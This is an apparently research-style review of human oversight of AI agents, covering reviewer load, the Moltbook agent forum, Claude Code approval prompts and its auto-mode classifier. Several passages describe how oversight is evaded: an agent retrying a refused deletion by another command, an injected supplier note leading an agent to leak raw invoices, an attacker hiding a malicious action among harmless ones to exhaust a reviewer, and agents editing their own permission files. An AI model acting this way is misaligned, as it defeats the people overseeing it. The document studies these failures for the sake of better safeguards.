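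*FleetScape* (2026) describes a measure called fan-out, which robotics researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone stays active divided by the time the person must spend on it. If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and reviewing them takes 30 minutes, its fan-out is two, so 1,000 such agents need 500 reviewers.

One person can be put in charge of more machines than they can supervise well. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, the US military research agency, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. US civil rules require a waiver for one person to pilot more than one small drone at a time. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), supervisors track each controller's workload and can move work elsewhere.

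All these figures are upper limits on how much people review. The owner of a single agent could easily review its actions, but does no reviewing while asleep. A researcher who wants to leave owners out of a simulation still has to find out how many of them check what their agents do.

### A limit on each reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues turn the idea of load per person into a rule. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can scrutinize. One of its remedies is to set reviewer capacity thresholds, which limit the work assigned to a reviewer in a given period to what they can sustain. The organization sets a separate threshold for each level of risk. If the load exceeds a threshold, the system must slow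 the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

In the queue condition, delays and pauses reduce $L$, and more reviewers increase $k$. The rule is meant to prevent people from leaving both unchanged and letting each reviewer look less carefully, which would raise $m$ only nominally. To detect this, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. This test is the most informative of these measures, since a low rate of overruling proves little on its own.

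The framework gives no numbers for the thresholds. It offers them as one option among many, for systems that a single organization controls. In a marketplace, each firm can pause only its own agents unless the marketplace's rules give someone wider powers.

A firm that adopts such a threshold makes its agents harder to simulate without people, because the agents' pace then depends on how many reviewers are working and how far behind they are. The same agents may trade more slowly on a Sunday than on a Monday. A researcher could reproduce the effect with a program that delays the agents whenever a simulated queue gets too long, but would need data on the real reviewers to set it up.

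### Reviewing only the actions that matter

People other than vendors also doubt that human review can scale. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, and that oversight then means choosing which agents deserve attention. Kazim proposes having AI systems monitor other AI systems while people set the rules and thresholds. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that spotting a problem doesn't prevent it. An automated monitor is easy to simulate because researchers can run the same monitor in the experiment, but the simulation still leaves out the people who receive its alerts.

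People who think review can scale usually argue that most actions don't need a human reviewer. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the high-impact, irreversible, unusual or low-confidence ones. If those make up 0.5% of the 60,000 actions, five reviewers use half their capacity and the average wait is three seconds. Targeted review may also catch more problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which it raised the share of real problems caught by about 15% over blanket review, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

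Whether 0.5% is realistic depends on how well the system identifies its doubtful actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If those shares applied to the 60,000 actions, the firm would need 196 reviewers for the first system and 148 for the second.

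A filter can also miss the cases it is there to catch. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, studied a method that gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The system decides clear cases itself and passes ambiguous ones to a person. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so a model can meet the 90% target by including the right label for 96% of ordinary cases and under 1% of rare, costly ones such as fraud. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the rate for the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets.

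These were tables of data on topics like credit, fraud and disease, not logs of agents' actions. The remedy also needs labeled examples of the rare class, which a firm won't have for a kind of failure it hasn't seen before.

Reviewing actions one at a time fails altogether when harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, a problem Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. If 300 buying agents each raise their bid by a dollar in response to the others, a reviewer could examine every bid and find nothing to refuse. To catch the problem, someone would have to watch the market as a whole.

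Kazim is right that people can't examine everything, but they can still have influence. Suppose the five reviewers examine 600 of the 60,000 actions each hour and change one in every hundred they see. That makes six effective interventions an hour, or one per 10,000 actions, the same rate as in the earlier calculation. If the interventions come at random times, the chance of at least one in any ten minutes is again 63%. So even reviewers who see only 1% of the actions can have too much influence for a researcher to leave them out of a simulation.

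## Moltbook: what owners still decide on a site for agents

In late January 2026, a Reddit-style forum called Moltbook opened where people could read but only AI agents could post. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and by January 31 they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some agents debated whether they were conscious, while others founded a religion about crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. It looked like an agent-only simulation running in public, too fast for any reader to keep up.

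The impression didn't last, and in *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) recounts how researchers at the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. About 1.5 million registered agents belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts. Reporters at 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent on the site. People clearly could take part, but it is much harder to tell how much of the agents' behavior they changed.

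### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act from its owner's computer or a rented server. The owner sets up the agent with plain text files. SOUL.md describes its character and values, HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do each time it wakes, and MEMORY.md summarizes its past. To join Moltbook, the agent reads another file, SKILL.md, which the site publishes. This file explains how to register and post, and suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its owner with that day.

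From then on, a timer wakes the agent. In the site's first weeks, the standard interval was four hours or more. Each time it wakes:

1. OpenClaw loads the text files into the model's prompt.
2. The agent fetches recent posts and any replies to its own.
3. It chooses whether to post, comment, vote or do nothing.
4. It sends any text to the site and goes dormant until the next cycle.

An agent can also wake early when another one mentions it. This cycle can run without human input, but an owner can intervene at any time. Editing SOUL.md can change everything the agent writes afterwards, while telling it to post about a particular subject may change only one post. An owner can also use a script to post from the agent's account, bypassing the model.

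### Guessing human influence from the timing of posts

Li tried to detect these interventions without access to the owners' computers. An agent on a timer should post at even intervals, he reasoned, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disturb the rhythm. He collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days, and calculated each author's coefficient of variation from the times of its posts:

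$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals between posts}}{\text{average interval}}$$

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at completely random times scores about 1. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts that Li required.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Regular, so probably autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
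| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Irregular, so probably under human influence | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li then traced six episodes that had made headlines. For each, he searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked how regularly its author posted, and compared the topic's share of posts before and after a security shutdown in early February. He attributed an episode to people if that author posted irregularly or if the topic's share fell by more than half.

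| Episode | First author's timing | Share of posts before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Human |
| "Crustafarianism," the crustacean religion | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human |
| Manifestos against humans | Unclear | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Human |
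| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Unclear |

Li stresses that no episode began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, he could classify the timing of only four first authors, and few authors posted at regular times. If those four had been picked at random from the 9,838, there would be a 51% chance that none was regular and a 39% chance that at least three were irregular. The fall in a topic's share is also ambiguous, because topics lose popularity on their own. Talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li doesn't attribute that to owners who stopped prompting.

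The comments provided more direct evidence of human involvement. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li collected from the first ten days, and nearly all of them appeared on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, so Li attributes all four to one operator with a script. He concedes that there might have been several operators, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The 32% figure also depends on which comments he collected. The four accounts' total is about 3% of the 3.86 million comments the site received in the 14 days.

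Li also tried to measure how long human influence lasts by comparing reply threads begun by irregular accounts with those begun by regular ones. In the irregular accounts' threads, opening posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65 and replies to those 16. For regular accounts, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. He fitted a decay curve to each series and concluded that human influence has a half-life of 0.58 levels of reply. But length is a poor measure of influence, because a short reply can take up the idea of a long post. Threads begun by irregular accounts also drew more comments, 24 on average compared with 15, so any human influence behind them may have reached more agents even as the replies got shorter.

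### Other reasons for uneven timing

In *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of agents that write about their own workings, Lewis (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence that a person is posting. An agent may run off schedule because another agent mentioned it or because a failed request triggered a retry. It may also go silent because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit with the model provider.

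An agent can also wake on time and choose not to post. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability $q$ each time. The coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is then $\sqrt{1-q}$. An agent that posts half the time has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in Li's unclear group. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as regular.

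The shutdown could push an agent's score above 1.0. Li says it lasted 44 hours, and he reports removing only intervals under a second. An agent might post every four hours for two days, lose 44 hours to the shutdown, and then post every four hours for another week. It would have 54 intervals of four hours and one of 44, with an average of 4.7 hours and a standard deviation of 5.3. Its score would be 1.13, so it would count as human-influenced even though it posted on schedule whenever the site was up.

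Lewis's data also make the origin of the consciousness episode less clear. Li describes the first post as being about error correction in several fields. It appears to be by an agent called Dominus, which wrote a post with a matching title. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than any human could type. Lewis treats similar speeds in three other agents as ruling out human puppeteering. That goes too far, because an owner could have told an agent to answer every thread about consciousness and let the model write the replies.

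To check his timing measure, Li scored posts for signs of human influence, such as advertising, reports of a finished assignment and forced talk about being an AI, and sorted owners by their accounts on X. Neither signal had a detectable association with timing (both came out at 0.04 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li concludes that each signal captures a different kind of human influence, but the result would look the same if timing captured none. Groups of similar posts dominated by irregular accounts did contain more spam, which somewhat supports his interpretation.

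Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. Moltbook reset every agent's access key, so owners had to log in again before their agents could post. He reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% figure conflicts with his finding that 54.8% of authors are irregular. He doesn't explain the difference, but 36.9% may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days and measured timing differently. With 54.8% as the baseline, the gap between early returners and authors overall shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

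Even 33 points may have little to do with prompting. Owners who log in within six hours are attentive, but their agents may write every word unaided afterwards. Anyone who posted both before the shutdown and just after it also has the long gap in their record, while many other authors posted only before or only after it. The early returners would therefore look more irregular even if no owner had prompted anything.

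Li's account of the restart also contradicts itself. He reports that human-influenced agents came back first, but he also says that timer-driven agents resumed before owners did because they needed no new login. He uses this second claim to explain why the share of regular accounts jumped from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. The shutdown's start date is uncertain too. His methods section gives 17:35 UTC on January 31, which would make the shutdown almost 68 hours long, while his introduction gives February 1, which fits a length of 44 hours.

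People may still have had considerable influence. Li cites an investigation in which Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. This is better evidence than timing, but it covers only a few posts that people chose to share. Li acknowledges that he had no sample of posts known to be human-prompted to check his method against. He also warns that errors may remain, because he went from collecting data to a manuscript in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools. His 54.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often owners intervened. It also counts authors rather than posts, and leaves out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times.

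### Influence that owners write in advance

An owner who never prompts an agent may still determine most of what it does. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a security analysis of 228,684 Moltbook posts, calls this "delegated agency." The owner's files set the agent's beliefs, tone, subjects and posting rules, and the software acts on them among other agents. The analysis classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. It notes that harmful posts needn't reflect any intent of the agent's own, since an owner can write manipulation or spam into its files.

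Owners don't write all of these instructions, either. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," and Lewis suspects that such lines explain much of the agents' contemplative tone. Li attributed the talk of "my human" to the site because the phrase was in Moltbook's SKILL.md. That file also encouraged agents to start discussions about the life of an AI agent, so by the same reasoning, the site may partly explain the talk of consciousness.

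Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested how much such settings matter on the live site. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Each agent started a session about every 20 minutes and completed roughly 400 sessions. One was a control with standard settings that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had different personality files, four used different models, and four had different operating rules. Of the four with different operating rules, two could act freely and two had to check each action for accuracy and safety. In each pair, one agent kept its memory between sessions and the other did not.

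| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities each agent joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Control | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The personality file affected style the most. "Oracle," whose file told it to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged nine words, while "Explainer" averaged 261. "Contrarian" used the most phrases of disagreement and asked the most questions. The operating rules had less effect on style, but an agent that had to check its actions and kept no memory joined the most communities, 11. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without a memory it didn't form a habit of returning to the same places.

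Each condition had only one agent, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Part of the large difference in length comes from the agents following instructions, since their files described how talkative each should be. The comparison of models with the control is also imperfect, because the control's wake-up prompt included an instruction to follow its personality file and the prompt for the four model agents did not. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that an owner's text can dominate an agent's style among thousands of strangers, but it doesn't show whether that text also changes what the other agents do.

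A researcher who wants to copy these instructions into a simulation would need the agents' SOUL.md files, which are on their owners' computers. Thousands of owners may each have written a different one. If the researcher gave every simulated agent the standard file instead, the agents would all be near-copies of Wilson and colleagues' control, with no Oracle or Contrarian among them.

Wilson and colleagues also tried to stop their agents from editing their own personality files. Ordinary owners can rewrite their agents' files at any time, and some agents have permission to rewrite their own. Even in this controlled experiment, the researchers had to restart stalled sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Such restarts make an agent's posting times less regular, even though nobody has told it what to write.

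### Two or three posts a day for each owner

At 30 seconds per post, one person would need about 358 hours to read a day's 43,000 posts. Divided among some 17,000 owners, those posts come to two or three each, or little more than a minute of reading. The site's 3.86 million comments over 14 days add about 16 per owner per day. On average, an owner could read everything their agents wrote in a day in under ten minutes.

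Owners would also have had time to react to their own agents' posts, even though Moltbook as a whole moved too fast for any one person to follow. Agents on the standard schedule waited at least four hours between visits, long enough for an owner to read the latest post and rewrite SOUL.md before the next visit. Owners couldn't stop a post that was already on the site, but they could change what their agents posted later.

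Some accounts posted far more than the average. Two accounts, which 10a Labs thinks probably belonged to one operator, published 7,179 posts on January 31, about a sixth of that day's total, including 4,999 in a single minute. The site had no rate limits at the time. An agent called eudaemon_0, one of the three that Lewis studied, produced 6,534 posts and comments in 11 days, or 594 a day, which would take its owner five hours a day to read. In both cases, one person's decision about an account had far more effect than a typical owner's.

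Nobody has measured how many owners read their agents' posts, or how many changed anything as a result. Records of prompts and file edits from a sample of owners' computers would help answer both questions.

### Moltbook since the sale to Meta

According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Meta confirmed on March 10, 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders joined Meta's AI laboratory. The site has kept growing. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyze over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They find that activity and popularity are very unequal and that attention to a post fades over time. Similar patterns appear in online communities where people write the posts, so a simulation could reproduce the patterns on Moltbook without settling whether owners matter.

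Discussions on Moltbook have become more technical. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame's analysis of 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments, compared the viral weeks with June to September. Posts with words about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, while posts about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. On October 1, the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, only 214,000 of them linked to a verified human owner. Its instructions now recommend that agents check in every 30 minutes instead of the original four hours, which leaves owners much less time to change anything between visits.

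Posting has also become far more concentrated. The ten most active accounts wrote 6% of the sampled posts in the viral weeks and 52% between June and September. Exame notes that heavy automation doesn't show that agents choose their own subjects, since an operator can still set them. If each of the ten accounts has its own owner, ten people could redirect about half of the site's new posts by each editing a text file. A simulated Moltbook in which every agent posts equally often would badly underestimate the effect of one such edit.

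## Approval gates: what happens when a person is asked

Moltbook's agents post without asking anyone first, but many programming agents have to stop at approval gates and ask a person for permission. Simulations without people leave these gates out. How much this omission matters depends on how people respond to the requests. The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer.

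### From request to refusal

A gate needs a rule about which actions trigger it. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, describes a manual mode in which the program asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading files in the project needs no permission. The rule varies by product. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else or submitting a workflow. Without the restriction on writing elsewhere, an agent could edit its own configuration file and change what it needs permission for.

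Users also change which actions need their approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

An approval request usually shows the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that gave too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

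Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough for a user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

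The agent then waits until the person answers. If another program started the agent and nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval.

A refusal stops one action, but the agent keeps working towards its goal. If a developer refuses a command that deletes some files, the agent may try a different command that deletes the same files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

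### How people answer

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% in March. But when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people click without reading. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%).

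The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the check let through. Using both together would therefore have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures come from the article that announced automated approval as the new default, so Anthropic had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and some may have guessed that nothing in a study could do real damage. They might have refused more often if their own projects had been at stake. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts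 may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 39% figure also needs careful interpretation, because people refuse plans for reasons other than danger. A developer may want a simpler design or a different library. In Claude Code, the option for refusing a plan is "No, keep planning," which is also how a user asks for changes. The figure is good evidence that people read plans and redirect the agent, but it doesn't show that they notice dangerous plans.

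Developers' own accounts suggest that they give many permission requests little attention. Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle these requests and let them pick more than one answer. Of the 107 who responded, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review.

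Developers who check an agent's finished code carefully aren't much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who closely review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approve at least one type of action without a close look. They may catch a bug in the code later, but a command that deletes a database will already have run. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help either. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't.

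### Many changed runs, little prevented harm

Every refusal is an effective intervention. If users refuse 3% of requests independently, the chance of at least one refusal in a run with $n$ prompts is $1 - 0.97^n$, which is 46% for 20 prompts and 95% for 100. As before, the true figures are probably lower, because some users refuse far more often than others. But if 95% of runs contain a refusal, the intervention bound allows almost any difference between the simulation and the deployment.

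The effect on harm can be much smaller. Let $g$ be the share of dangerous actions that reach a person, $c$ the share of those that the person refuses, and $s$ the share of refusals after which the agent doesn't do the same damage some other way. If harm is proportional to the number of dangerous actions that go through, then

$$H_{\text{dep}} = H_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - gcs)$$

where $H_{\text{dep}}$ is the harm rate in the deployment and $H_{\text{sim}}$ the rate in a simulation without people. Suppose every dangerous action reaches a person, no refused action returns in another form, and people catch 13.6%, as the testers did. If 10 in 1,000 simulated runs end in damage, the deployment would have 8.6. The simulation overstates the harm by about 16%, which is a small error by the standards of the forecasts described earlier. If a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions with the checks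 off, the deployment figure rises to 9.0 and the error shrinks further.

Users can refuse requests often and still prevent little harm, because most refusals have nothing to do with danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 requests, users refuse about 30, and there is only a 14% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they step in mostly because an agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

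A simulation of programming agents without people might therefore produce about the right number of accidents, even if its agents write quite different software than they would with people involved. The formula leaves out one indirect effect. A developer who corrects a misunderstanding at step 10 may prevent a dangerous command at step 60 that would not have looked dangerous in the approval prompt. The tester experiment can't measure this effect because its dangerous commands did not come from the agent's own mistakes.

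### A reviewer who gets tired

If people refuse less as a session goes on, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A program scores each action for risk, and every action that reaches a chosen threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests so far, $\ell$:

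$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

$C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, 80% after 35 requests, and 20% from 65 onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a programming agent, most of them difficult cases. He classed 83 as dangerous, meaning that the agent should at least ask first.

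| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person to approve more actions helps at first, because fewer dangerous ones run without review. Beyond the safest share of actions to review, each extra request adds little protection and uses up attention that the reviewer needs for later requests.

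The formula also implies a test for any single request. If the action has a chance $q$ of being dangerous, asking about it prevents $qr$ dangerous actions on average. But the request also moves every later one further along, and while the reviewer is tiring, that lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02. If $D$ dangerous actions are still to come during that stretch, asking helps only when

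$$qr > 0.02\,D$$

With a reliability of 0.8 and five dangerous actions to come, the agent should ask only if the action has more than a 12.5% chance of being dangerous.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 tires quickly when a cautious program asks about 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one has a 40% chance of approval. If the program asks about only 26%, the reviewer stays reliable until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions.

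No human reviewers took part in any of this. Turan assumes that reliability falls steadily with each request, and acknowledges that his result follows from this assumption. His simulated reviewer also never recovers, even overnight. Results from Anthropic's testers give some support to the idea that reliability declines, since the share of dangerous commands they refused fell by about 70% between the early and late prompts. But Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness can't explain most of what they missed.

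### When a gate works

Other experiments have found people much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers were. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 actions, which the program described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

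Hossain and colleagues tested how much context matters by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varying what the prompt showed. Some volunteers saw a short description of the action. Others also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. A third version had the same facts but connected the earlier steps to the consequence of approving. In the invoice example, volunteers could read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

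| Experiment | What people saw | Requests per person | Unsafe or unrequested actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A shell command | Varied, one dangerous | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | A plain description | 18, seven unrequested | 59.6% | About 8 seconds (average) |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 12, six unsafe | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds |
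| Hossain and colleagues | Instructions and full log | 12, six unsafe | 67.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, linked to the consequence | 12, six unsafe | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment clearly made better decisions when they had more information, although the last improvement, from the log to the linked version, could be due to chance. They still approved 85.8% of the harmless requests in the linked version, compared with 91.7% in the short one, so general suspicion doesn't fully explain the extra refusals.

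The high refusal rates would probably not carry over to ordinary work. When half the requests are unsafe, people soon learn to expect them, but a developer may go weeks without seeing one. The unwanted actions also varied in severity. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

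According to the harm formula, a gate must meet three conditions to do much better than 13.6%. Consequential actions must reach a person, or $g$ will be low. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues (65%) also wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The person then needs enough context and time to recognize the danger, or $c$ will be low. Finally, a refusal must rule out other ways of doing the same damage, or $s$ will be low.

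Each request needs context and time, which limits how many there can be. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests take 55 minutes, and few people would spend that long supervising a program meant to save them work. Ten requests take under six minutes. But reducing the number of requests isn't enough alone. Yan had a model screen the actions for a second group and pass on only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who judged all 18 actions.

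A good gate would be easy to add to the camera sale. The buying agent would ask once, just before paying, and show the price, the seller's description and the buyer's instructions. A gate on each of the six messages would interrupt the buyer six times and probably protect him less. Plan approval in Claude Code comes close to the single gate, because the user makes one important decision before the agent changes any code. Simulation designers should be especially wary of leaving that gate out. If users reject 39% of first plans, about four in ten runs would start differently without the users.

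### When a program gives the approval

Many Claude Code users no longer see most of these requests. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place, so a deployment can have an approval gate with almost no human review.

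The program allows most actions, including file reads and most edits inside the project, without consulting the classifier. The classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files, so neither the agent nor an attacker can use that text to persuade it to approve an action. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first pass flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsidered them.

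When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

Estimates of how much the classifier catches vary widely. It blocked 89% of the commands in the tester experiment. In March, it had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded the user's permission. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where that mistake is easier to make. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions falling outside the classifier's scope.

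In a simulation, the automated check may matter far more than the person it replaces. If the check stops 89% of dangerous actions, a simulation that omits it will show about nine times the actual harm. Omitting people who stop 13.6% of dangerous actions would overstate the harm by 16%. If the check misses 81% of dangerous actions, omitting it overstates the harm by only about 23%.

Data from real use suggest that auto mode's advantage over human approval is smaller than in the tester experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, a ratio of 2.6. The refusal rates in the experiment would predict a ratio of about eight. The comparison is inconclusive because users chose their own mode, a model graded the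 harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The check also changes what happens in a run, though perhaps less often than users do. At Gusto, a software company that adopted auto mode, it blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

Researchers can run the same check in a simulation, but they have to turn it on. In recent versions, Claude Code agents started by another program run in manual mode unless the researcher chooses otherwise. Claude Code then refuses every action that needs approval, because nobody is there to give it, so the simulated agents are more restricted than real ones. If the researcher turns off all the checks so the agents can act, they become less restricted than real ones. Auto mode is the closest match, and it matters particularly for groups of agents because the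 classifier also reviews the messages that Claude Code agents send one another. The match is still not exact, because after three blocks in a row a real user gets a request to approve, while a simulated agent with no user continues without the blocked action.

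## Batching, rate limits and halts

An approval gate stops one agent at a time. A firm or marketplace can also slow many agents at once. It can collect their actions and release or review them together (batching), cap how many they take in a given time (a rate limit), or stop all activity for a while (a halt). Each of these can give people time to examine what the agents are doing, but it also changes how the agents affect one another, even if nobody uses the time. A simulation without people can reproduce this change in the agents' interactions, because a timer or counter is part of the environment. Its results are wrong only where somebody would have acted during the wait.

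### Reading a sample of the day's work

Suppose the marketplace in the camera sale holds each night's deals until nine in the morning, when an employee reviews them. Reading 10,000 deals at 30 seconds each would take her 83 hours, so she picks some at random. If a share $b$ of the deals is bad and she checks $n$ of them, her chance of finding at least one bad deal is

$$1 - (1-b)^n$$

| Share of deals that are bad | Chance of finding one in 100 checks | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
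|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

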